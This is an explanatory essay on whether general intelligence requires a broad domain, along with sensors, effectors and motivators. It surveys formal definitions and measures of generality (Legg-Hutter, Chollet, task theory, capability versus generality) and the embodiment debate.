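# Does general intelligence need a broad domain? How the breadth of an agent's world relates to generalisation

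## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem rather than one. The usual illustration compares a chess computer with a person. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess, not even checkers, a simpler game on the same board. People design moon rockets and do algebra, although their distant ancestors did neither and so could not have passed on an instinct for them. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the rocket example, and Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Artificial General Intelligence* gives the algebra one. Both attribute the difference to people's ability to learn whole fields that nothing in their biology prepared them for.

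Deep Blue and a person differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot settle which difference makes a person's intelligence general. Deep Blue's world was a chessboard, whereas a person grows up among tools, weather, animals and other people, with eyes and hands to explore them and hunger and curiosity as motives. Perhaps that broad world is what makes a mind general, or perhaps the human brain is simply a better learner and would have become general in a much narrower world.

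Some of the disagreement is about words. In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson review a similar dispute in evolutionary psychology, over whether the mind consists of special-purpose or general-purpose parts. They found that loose use of "domain" had left many supporters and critics talking past each other.

### The terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts dogs, worms, lamps and corporations as agents. The environment is what the agent acts on, and consists of the possible states, how actions change them, and what the agent can observe. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the states are the positions of a player and a box on a walled grid, the actions are moves and pushes, and the player can see everything.

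An agent receives observations through its sensors, such as eyes or cameras, and acts through its effectors, such as hands or motors. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, also count the strings of bits that enter and leave a program. By this definition, practically every agent has sensors and effectors, so the claim that general intelligence needs them is close to trivial. The claim is interesting only if it means a particular sort of sensors and effectors, such as those of a body. An embodied agent perceives and acts from a position inside a physical or simulated space, as a delivery robot does in a corridor.

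An agent with a body can still have a narrow world. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never varies and the only actions are to accept or reject a part. Its environment is much simpler than that of a program they also describe, which flies a detailed simulator of a 747 and must choose among a wide variety of actions in real time.

The LessWrong post *disentangling competence and intelligence* argues for leaving equipment out of the concept of intelligence altogether. Its example is a company, which outperforms any individual in many domains but also senses and acts on the world by quite different means. Unless those means are accounted for, the company's greater competence is poor evidence that it is more intelligent.

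A motivator is whatever gives an agent something to pursue. It may be a drive such as hunger, a reward signal, or a goal that somebody assigns. The term comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) uses it for any mechanism or representation inside an agent that, given the agent's beliefs, tends to prompt, alter or select actions. In the paper's example, a robot nursemaid with limited attention has to keep robot babies out of ditches, keep their batteries charged, and separate them when crowding makes them hit one another. Other agents have no internal motives. Russell and Norvig point out that a calculator's square-root function does its job perfectly without representing the standard of success that people judge it by.

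A domain is a family of environments and tasks that share enough structure for a skill learned in one to be useful in the others. Medicine is an example. A sub-domain is a part of a domain with its own regularities, so skill in one sub-domain does not by itself give skill in another. A surgeon's training would be of some use in psychiatry, but it would not make the surgeon a psychiatrist. A domain's breadth is how many different sub-domains it contains and how much they differ in the abilities they require. Breadth is hard to quantify because, according to *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, no mature formal theory of generality exists yet.

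Generalisation can be in-domain or cross-domain. In-domain generalisation is success on new tasks in a familiar environment, as when an agent trained to shop in a simulated web store finds a product it never had to look for in training. Cross-domain generalisation is success in environments that were absent from training and differ in states, actions or goals, as when the same agent solves Sokoban puzzles, which it has never practised. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain and a move from shopping to mathematics as cross-domain, which suggests that the border is partly a matter of degree. One kind can improve while the other worsens. In the paper's preliminary runs, scores on the training environment rose while scores on unseen environments fell. When training on one environment lowers performance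 in another, the effect is called negative transfer.

### Two readings of "need"

The statement that general intelligence needs a broad domain can be either a claim about what "general" means or a hypothesis about how general agents arise.

On the constitutive reading, being general means being competent across a broad domain. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) takes this view, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) does too, defining generality as the breadth of cognitive functions that a system can replicate across areas such as language and vision. Under definitions like these, an agent that can only play chess is not general, and no experiment could show that it is.

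On the developmental reading, an agent becomes general only by learning in a broad domain. This is a causal claim that could turn out to be false. *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay by Peter Voss in the Kurzweil Library, comes close to this view by describing general intelligence as goal-directed learning from sense data and two-way interaction with a data-rich environment.

One can accept the first reading and reject the second. Russell and Norvig imagine an agent that works from a lookup table in which its designer has written the right action for every possible sequence of observations. With a big enough table, the agent would be competent in any number of domains without having learned anything. Russell and Norvig use the example to explain why nobody should build such an agent. A table for chess alone would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, filling it in would take absurdly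 long, and the agent could not adapt to any change its designer had not foreseen. These are good reasons to expect that real agents must learn, but they do not show that the learning has to happen in a broad world, so that part of the developmental claim needs evidence.

Even people who share the constitutive reading disagree about what has to be broad. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important ones among those. The first criterion matters for a newborn baby, which can do none of the tasks yet but can learn them better than any other animal.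 François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses the learning standard, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to some scope of application.

The essay *Some General Aspects of Intelligence* (2016) similarly distinguishes a general mechanism from a general set of skills. The algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was fairly general, since variants of it went on to excel at chess and Atari video games. But each variant had to train afresh for each game, so each trained player was a specialist in one game.

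How well a system performs is separate from how general it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser was writing just after OpenAI said that, with its model Astra, AGI might have arrived or be close. Musser notes that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

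"Domain" is also ambiguous because it can mean either the world an agent learns in or the world where people later use it. Developers often give language-model agents their final training in a handful of environments and then release them into far more varied work. Liu and colleagues study this situation by training agents in one environment and testing them in three others. Conversely, a model trained on much of the internet may be used only to sort invoices. For the developmental reading, the informative cases are those where the world of use is broader than the world of training, or at least different from it, because an agent that has already practised in every environment where it is used may succeed without generalising much.

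The claim could also be that breadth in training is necessary for generality, or that it is sufficient. One agent that became general in a narrow world would refute the first version, and one that trained broadly and stayed narrow would refute the second. In the page from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, Alice, new in town, memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Suppose Alice lives in fifty towns and memorises her routes in each. Her world has been very broad, but she is as lost as ever in the fifty-first town, so breadth is not sufficient for a learner like her. After studying one town, Beth can find her way to addresses she has never visited, so in this small case breadth of experience was not necessary either.

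Most experiments test whether adding environments to training raises average performance in environments left out of training. Even a large improvement would not show that breadth is necessary or sufficient.

### How the agents in the experiments learn

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode. The reward comes from outside: Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes it a product of the environment. When the agent is a language model, its actions are pieces of text, and often the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end for success or failure. A popular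 method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and grades each attempt against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in that attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. A model therefore needs some chance of success before this kind of training can start. Liu and colleagues found that their model's success rate in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they first had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations.

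Pretraining comes before any of this. A network predicts each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the words that followed more probable. Nothing responds to the network's outputs, and it has no task beyond prediction. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because predicting text well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world the text describes. This complicates the later experiments, whether or not text counts as a world in its own right. A language model that undergoes reinforcement learning in a single environment has already encountered, through text, much of what people write about. The effects of training in a narrow domain can therefore be seen only in an agent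 that starts from random parameters in a simulated world, with no earlier exposure to anything else.

### Where the views part

There are three competing views. The first is that general intelligence needs a rich world, together with sensors, effectors and motivators. This view draws much of its appeal from the human case. The second is that generality lies in the learner, and that text can be a rich enough world. Agüera y Arcas holds a version of this view: "We got AGI when we started to have language". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defend the third view, that every intelligence is specialised. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks their survival depended on, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots.

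The disagreement comes down to four points. One is what an agent needs internally to succeed at many goals, and in particular whether it needs a world model, meaning enough information to predict how its actions change its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could do without one, since the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the environment, any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have a world model. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained, so it doesn't show what kind of training could produce a general agent.

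A second disagreement is over whether training in more environments makes an agent better in environments it has never seen, or whether the kind of environment matters more than the number. Views also differ on whether an agent can learn from text most of what a body would teach it, or whether it can learn some things only by moving around and coming into contact with objects. A further disagreement is over whether an agent needs motives of its own, such as an animal's hunger, or does just as well with a goal someone gives it.

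## How a domain and its breadth are defined and measured

To find out whether agents become general by learning in a broad world, we need to measure how broad a world is. Counting environments is not enough, because a thousand mazes with different walls require less variety of skill than one maze, one kitchen and one courtroom. Some of the definitions below specify only what counts as an environment, while others also specify how different two tasks are or which tasks matter.

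Text is a useful test case for all of them. It could count as a single domain, because a language model's inputs and outputs are all strings of characters. But those strings can be recipes, proofs, contracts or love letters, and someone who writes good recipes may be bad at proofs, so text could also count as thousands of domains. Whether an agent that learned only from text was trained on a broad or a narrow domain depends on which count is right.

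### All computable environments at once

*Universal Intelligence* turns the phrase "a wide range of environments" into a formula for an agent's intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the rule it uses to pick each action given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is one environment, including its rewards, which define the goal. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. $E$ is the set of all environments that satisfy this limit and that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

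Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests reward people for preferring the simpler pattern, and the formula does the same for agents.

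Deep Blue scores very badly by this standard. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one term in the sum and has little weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten. The basic learner earns a little reward in a vast number of environments, so it ranks above Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

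The formula does not group environments into sub-domains. Each term depends only on the complexity of one environment and the agent's success in it, so the sum does not reflect how environments are related. An agent that earns its reward in endless variants of one maze gets the same score as an agent that earns an equal weighted reward from mazes, card games and negotiations. The formula covers a broad domain only because $E$ already contains everything, and it does not measure how broad a smaller set of environments is.

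It therefore does not determine how many domains there are in text. A program that simulates correspondents of every kind is one environment in $E$, a program that simulates only a tax office is another, and the sum includes both. The measure is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are defining intelligence, and a practical test could only approximate their definition.

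### A theory of how tasks differ

Dividing a domain into sub-domains requires a way to describe how tasks are related. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that AI researchers have no theory of this. Aircraft designers can change the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation and know what the change means for the plane, but AI researchers who move from a board game to question-answering have no comparable way to tell how different the two tasks are.

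Their basic unit is the task-environment, which pairs a task (states to reach and states to avoid) with the environment in which an agent must perform it. They describe the environment by listing its variables, the values each can take, the starting state, the laws by which the variables change, and any relations that always hold. In their example, an agent must drive a car from position 2 to beyond position 10 before a deadline. The car has 10 units of energy and a mass of 2. The agent can observe only the position and can control only the power, from 0 to 10. Full power is fastest, but it would use up the energy in one second.

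Once a task is written out like this, it is easy to see how its variants relate to it. Friction, wind or hills make the driving task harder without changing its nature, and requiring the car to stop as well adds one clause to the goal. Tasks that differ only in their starting state or fuel budget are closely related, while tennis and football are distantly related. A full theory would also let researchers break tasks into parts, build new tasks to specification, and estimate how much time and energy each needs. The 2016 paper describes this work as only just begun, and its outline covers only physical tasks.

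The approach compares tasks without reference to any learner, so researchers can judge whether two tasks are alike without training an agent. But tasks belong to the same domain because skill at one carries over to another, and similar physics does not guarantee that. Most people can carry a broom across a room but cannot balance it upright on their palm, although both tasks involve the same objects and physical laws.

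Whether text counts as one domain or many depends on which variables belong to the environment. If they are only the characters on a screen, all text tasks are closely related. If they also include what the text is about, such as the patient's condition in a doctor's letter, there are as many families of text task as there are subjects to write about. Thórisson and colleagues want a task-environment to include every aspect of the world that matters for completing the task, so their approach would divide text into thousands of domains.

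### Skill gained over a stated scope

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* brings the learner back in. Its definition always refers to a scope, the set of tasks over which somebody chooses to measure intelligence. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, on the ground that human-relevant tasks are the only scope people can meaningfully assess for now. With the notation slightly simplified, the intelligence of a system is:

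$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $P$ is priors, the share of the solution the system contained before training. $E$ is now experience, the relevant and new information the system received in training, rather than the set of environments. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test departs from the training.

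Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same level. For both, $GD$ is 0.6 and $P$ is 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Dividing $GD$ by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the quick learner and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the slow one. By this measure, the quick learner is twice as intelligent at this game, although both play equally well. Chollet divides by priors and experience because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough of either. For example, a program that stores past situations and repeats its response to the most similar one can master any video game, given unlimited examples.

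Generalisation difficulty compares the shortest program that passes the test with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is the share of the first program that one would still have to write if one already had the second. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer. To be ready for novelty, a learner therefore has to keep more information than its training strictly required.

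Chollet also grades generalisation by how new the situations are. Local generalisation is success on new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation is success across a category of tasks, including in situations the developers did not foresee, such as a household robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation is success on new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Local generalisation is in-domain, and extreme generalisation is clearly cross-domain. Where the coffee robot falls between them depends on how much kitchens differ.

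The same machinery gives a distance between two tasks:

$$GD_{1 \to 2} = \frac{H(Sol_2 \mid Sol_1)}{H(Sol_2)}$$

$H(Sol_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that solves task 2, and $H(Sol_2 \mid Sol_1)$ is the extra length needed when the solution to task 1 is already available. Suppose the shortest good summariser is 100 units long, the shortest good translator is 200, and they have 70 units in common. Getting a summariser from the translator takes 30 more units, a difficulty of 30/100 = 0.3, while getting a translator from the summariser takes 130 more, a difficulty of 130/200 = 0.65.

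On this account, text may be close to a single domain for an agent that starts with a large and varied skill, but many domains for one that starts with a small skill. This is probably the most useful formal definition for the question of breadth, because it ties the distance between tasks to what a learner could carry over from one to another. But the lengths, like $K$, are uncomputable, so researchers have to estimate them by training agents on one task and testing them on another.

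### Capability and generality as separate numbers

A scope leaves open how an agent's successes are distributed within it. Two numbers can separate how capable an agent is from how evenly it succeeds. Both start from a scale of difficulty $h$ and a curve $\psi(h)$, the share of tasks at difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve. Spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, in which the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Generality is the reciprocal of spread:

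$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, evenly distributed over difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above, while the second solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both solve 50 tasks and have a capability of 5. For the first agent, $\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh$ is 12.5, so the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and generality is infinite. For the second, the integral is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and generality is 0.2. The table adds a third agent, which solves only the harder half of the tasks.

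| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the easy ones | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| A scattered half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the hard ones | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Anyone who knows the first agent's capability can predict from a task's difficulty alone whether the agent will solve it, but difficulty does not predict which tasks the scattered agent will solve. The scattered agent may fail at random, or it may be good at algebra and ignorant of geometry. Either way it fails some easy tasks, so the measure can detect a neglected sub-domain even if nobody has divided the tasks into sub-domains beforehand. For example, on letter-series puzzles like those in intelligence tests, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones with a different kind of pattern, and they scored as less general than most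 of the humans.

By this measure, an assistant that can do all simple tasks but nothing harder is perfectly general. The measure does not capture how broad the collection of tasks is. If all 100 tasks are chess problems, a chess program that solves every one up to some level of difficulty gets an infinite score. The ranking of agents can also change with the scale of difficulty, which may be based on the tasks themselves, such as the size of a maze or the number of items to remember, or on how many other agents fail.

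Text behaves as one domain for a model if, when all text tasks are ranked together by difficulty, the model starts to fail at about the same point in every subject. If it answers hard questions about chemistry but fails easy ones about contracts, text contains at least two domains for that model.

### How evaluators draw the lines

People who evaluate AI systems need something they can apply now, and they mostly rely on verbal scales and lists of abilities. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, give a scale of five degrees of generality adapted from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel:

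1. Single specialty: the agent masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its ability even to close relatives.
2. Task domain mastery: it masters a set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games.
3. Multiple task domain mastery: it succeeds in domains that call on different cognitive capabilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones.
4. Majority task domain mastery: it succeeds in most human cognitive domains.
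5. Fully general: it can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were responding to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which graded performance in fine steps, from unskilled humans up to better than every human, but divided systems only into "narrow" and "general". The five-step scale sensibly separates the second and third degrees at the point where tasks stop sharing a structure and begin to need different abilities. The fourth degree is harder to apply, because "the majority of human cognitive task domains" has no definite meaning until someone lists the domains.

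Psychologists have lists of cognitive abilities. The current Stanford-Binet intelligence test, for example, covers five areas: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Major theories of human intelligence arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with skill at particular tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor at the top. Researchers can also use these lists to describe which abilities a training environment requires. Chollet warns against using them as a strict template for AI, because psychologists still dispute how many abilities there are and the lists may be too specific to humans.

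Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler thought the original Binet intelligence tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and so put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage. His own tests combine verbal parts, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, with non-verbal parts, such as picture completion and assembling objects. By this standard, text covers several domains but not all of them.

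Nearly any task, though, can easily be put into words. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that Centaur's developers wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text for the system, a language model trained further on more than ten million human decisions. The experiments form one domain when grouped by channel (text), but five named categories, including memory and decision-making, plus a miscellaneous one when grouped by subject. The paper argues that Centaur's success in predicting people's choices shows at most that it can imitate behaviour across many tasks expressed in language. If so, a long list of tasks, all converted into text, can make a system look broader than it is.

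Another drawback of lists is that developers can prepare for them. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Chollet comments that in cases like this it is the developers who solve the test. Adding more known tasks does not help much, since developers can prepare for those too.

In *General intelligence test*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a test that avoids fixed lists. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm does well in every possible environment, and therefore defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't behave stupidly in a new environment. The examiner picks a problem outside the agent's known area of competence and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The examiner may even change the rules partway through, because a success reveals more when there are fewer restrictions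 on what the test could be.

The proposal has gaps, some of which Armstrong concedes. It doesn't define "stupidly", and people behave stupidly in many domains, so generality becomes a matter of degree. One commenter asked whether humans would fail in a world where past events are less likely to recur. The examiner also has to know where the agent's competence ends, which is easy for Deep Blue but hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

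Of these writers, only Armstrong raises the text question directly. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The test seems to require generality because there are far too many possible conversations to prepare answers for them all. Armstrong suspects that the range of conversations may be smaller than it looks, so that internet data and some fairly clever algorithms could carry a conversation as well as a human does. Text would then be one domain that a specialist could master, and the examiner would have to test for generality with practical problems in the real world. A commenter objected that people can discuss practical problems too. The reply was that describing an action as well as a human is often much easier than performing it.

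### Whether the body belongs to the agent

Another commenter on *General intelligence test* answered that an AI without a human-like body cannot make human-like movements, and that the Turing test uses text to avoid penalising it for this. The two commenters disagree about whether a missing body is a shortcoming of the agent or a feature of its situation.

*FraMoTEC*, by Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, treats an agent's body as part of the environment. It describes a software kit for building simulated physical tasks that test only the agent's controller, or "mind". The kit therefore defines sensors and effectors as lists of variables that the controller can read or set. A designer can turn a car race into a parking task by requiring the car to end up between two points. The designer can also change the car's controls, so that the controller sets speed and steering angle instead of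 pushing the car directly along each axis. Under this convention, changing the controls changes the task but not the agent. Evaluators can also work out what is physically possible without knowing anything about the controller. For example, no controller can get a car across the finish line without enough fuel.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convenience. Thórisson and colleagues formally define an agent as a controller and a body, but they include the body's limits in their theory of tasks because the body connects the agent to its environment.

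In everyday speech, people usually count the body as part of the agent. They say that a bird can fly, not that it lives in an environment equipped with wings. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, this convention implies something nobody would accept, that a person who loses both legs becomes less intelligent because they can achieve fewer goals in many environments.

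Separating competence from intelligence, as in the earlier example of the company, avoids this result. Intelligence is then only the process by which an agent builds and revises its understanding. If an agent goes blind in one eye, its competence drops at once, and its intelligence lets it adjust to seeing with the other. When an agent is already well adapted to a stable environment, intelligence in this sense may make no difference to its competence. An observer can then detect the agent's intelligence only by changing the circumstances, much as Armstrong's examiner would.

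According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues hold that the ability to act physically makes a system more general, but that a system can be general without it. This view fits the division above fairly well.

Whether the body counts as part of the agent or part of the environment affects what it means to say that general intelligence needs a body. If the body is part of the environment, the claim is about which environments an agent can learn from, and researchers can test it by giving the same controller different bodies. If the body is part of the agent, a controller with wheels and the same controller with arms are two different agents. The one with arms may succeed at more tasks because it can pick things up, even if it has learned nothing that the other could not.

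## The view that generality needs a rich world with sensors, effectors and motivators

The only general intelligence anyone has been able to study closely, the human kind, grew up in a rich world with a body and appetites. Perhaps that is no accident. Different writers have defended different parts of this idea, and put together, the parts make the following argument:

1. A learner acquires only the distinctions that pay off in its world.
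2. In a narrow world, shortcuts pay off even if they would fail elsewhere.
3. When several sub-domains have some structure in common, learning that structure costs less than learning a separate trick for each.
4. Sensors let the variety of the world reach the agent.
5. Effectors let the agent find out what causes what.
6. Motivators determine which of the many things an agent could learn are worth learning.
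7. Therefore an agent becomes generally intelligent only by learning in a broad world, with sensors, effectors and motivators.

The claims about payoffs, shortcuts, shared structure and causes are empirical and could turn out false for some learners. The claim about sensors is nearly true by definition, since an agent can't learn from something that never reaches it. The claim about motivators is also true by definition if any training signal counts as a motivator, but it is empirical if it means that the agent must have drives of its own.

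### Why a narrow world would produce narrow agents

A cricketer can catch a ball without working out where it will land. Seth explains in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that if the fielder runs so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball has zero acceleration, they will reach the ball before it hits the ground. An agent that only caught balls would gain little from learning more physics than that, but the rule would not help it throw the ball back.

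AI researcher Richard Ngo tells Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that an agent in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb. He says it needs something better if it faces a wide range of environments, if its tasks take a long time, or if it has little data to learn from. If long tasks or scarce data can also push an agent beyond memorised rules, breadth may not be the only way to make agents general.

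Having several sub-domains might favour learning the structure they share over learning a separate trick for each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each trick takes 20 units of training, while the shared structure takes 60 units once, plus 5 units to adapt it to each sub-domain. With one sub-domain, the trick takes 20 units and the shared structure 65. With four, both approaches take 80. With ten, the tricks take 200 and the shared structure 110. Unrelated tasks would not produce this saving, because they have no common structure to learn.

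Even if all this is right, it shows only that a broad world makes generality worth the resources it takes. Ngo has also discussed the separate question of whether a learner will find this more efficient solution.

### Sensors, effectors and drives

In his 2002 essay in the Kurzweil Library, Peter Voss defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle, and requires the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. An autonomous learner picks up patterns from what it senses and runs its own experiments. It uses its goals to select from a mass of noisy data, and it keeps building on what it knows as goals and environments change. It therefore needs senses, a store of knowledge and some means of acting. Voss allows the world to be virtual and the goals to be hard-wired, set from outside or generated by the agent, so he does not require an animal's body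 and drives.

Voss thinks sensors should do more than supply variety. The world contains far more detail than any agent can process, so developers usually select and format the data beforehand. Voss objects that the intelligence in that step belongs to the developers. A general agent would have to decide where to look and how closely, so its actions must include adjusting its own senses. He also thinks that concepts get their meaning from interactive perception, and that a system without it cannot ground its knowledge in reality. Language models are an obvious test of that claim, because they learn most of their concepts from text that people have written.

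Voss's account fits the argument if a distinction can be useful just by helping the learner make sense of its data, because his learner acquires some patterns through mere exposure, without any reward. He also points out that generality has a drawback. Other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its developers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. General ability is therefore a handicap in a world that contains only chess.

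For Voss, senses and actuators serve a central network of knowledge. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes robots that have no central system. They are built from independent parts that work in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. One part might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. Brooks reports that these robots, which he called "Creatures", operated without supervision in ordinary offices. This is good evidence that useful behaviour can come from perception and action without a central reasoner, but much weaker evidence about generality, because the robots had sensors and effectors in the real world and none of them became general.

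*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts the goal of studying complete agents in real environments but argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It proposes operating systems and databases as alternatives, partly because experiments in them take less money and expertise. On this view, the rich world does not have to be physical. A program that can list the files on a computer and move them has a sensor and an effector, in a world that other users keep changing.

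Effectors help an agent learn about causes, because watching alone can mislead. An agent that only watches a farmyard will find that the cock crows before sunrise, but if it can keep the cock quiet, it will find that the sun rises anyway. However, a written account of that experiment could teach the same lesson, so an agent's need to know about causes doesn't show that it needs effectors of its own.

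Of the recent papers that treat sensors, effectors and motivators as requirements for general intelligence, *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Minai expects any AGI agent, physical or virtual, to have sensors and effectors, and considers internal drives critical. He argues that an agent without curiosity, self-preservation or goals of its own could not succeed in a complex and hazardous world. He regards language models' knowledge of the physical world as second-hand "book learning".

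But an agent can meet Minai's definition of general intelligence without a broad domain, because the definition requires it to exploit its *native* environment in almost all the situations it meets there, including very new ones. A fish that copes with nearly everything in its lake could qualify, although the lake is a small part of the world. So one can hold that general intelligence needs sensors, effectors and drives without holding that it needs competence across many domains. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, quotes the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, generalisation and other abilities. Conversely, then, if they are right, an agent in a broad world might need only one simple motivator.

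Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list four things that language models need for human-level general intelligence: embodiment, symbol grounding (a connection between internal representations and things in the world), an understanding of causes, and memory. Their idea of embodiment is unusually demanding because it includes sentience, the ability to feel sensations and have subjective experiences. Yet they note that human senses and movements are not generally better than those of other higher animals, and they attribute much of humans' cognitive superiority to language. This fits poorly with requiring a body. If chimpanzees have comparable bodies but lack general intelligence, a body is at most one of the things general intelligence needs.

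Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a longer list of twenty-three constraints and argues that progress on one can't substitute for progress on another. Grounding is on the list partly because people build their concepts by sensing and handling the things that words stand for. Bakshi concedes that humans are the only example available and tries not to mistake human peculiarities for requirements. A property stays on the list only if a system without it couldn't acquire competence in some non-trivial class of domains and two independent lines of research support it. Applying the first condition requires knowing what a system without the property could do. With only one example to study, that judgement has to be based on argument, and a single competent system without the property would refute it.

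### Complex environments in evolution

Biology offers more than one example if the question is about cognition in general and not human-level intelligence. In the chapter *Naturalism and teleology* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes the *environmental complexity thesis*, that cognition has the function of helping an agent cope with a complex environment. A function here is an effect that explains why a trait exists, usually because natural selection favoured it.

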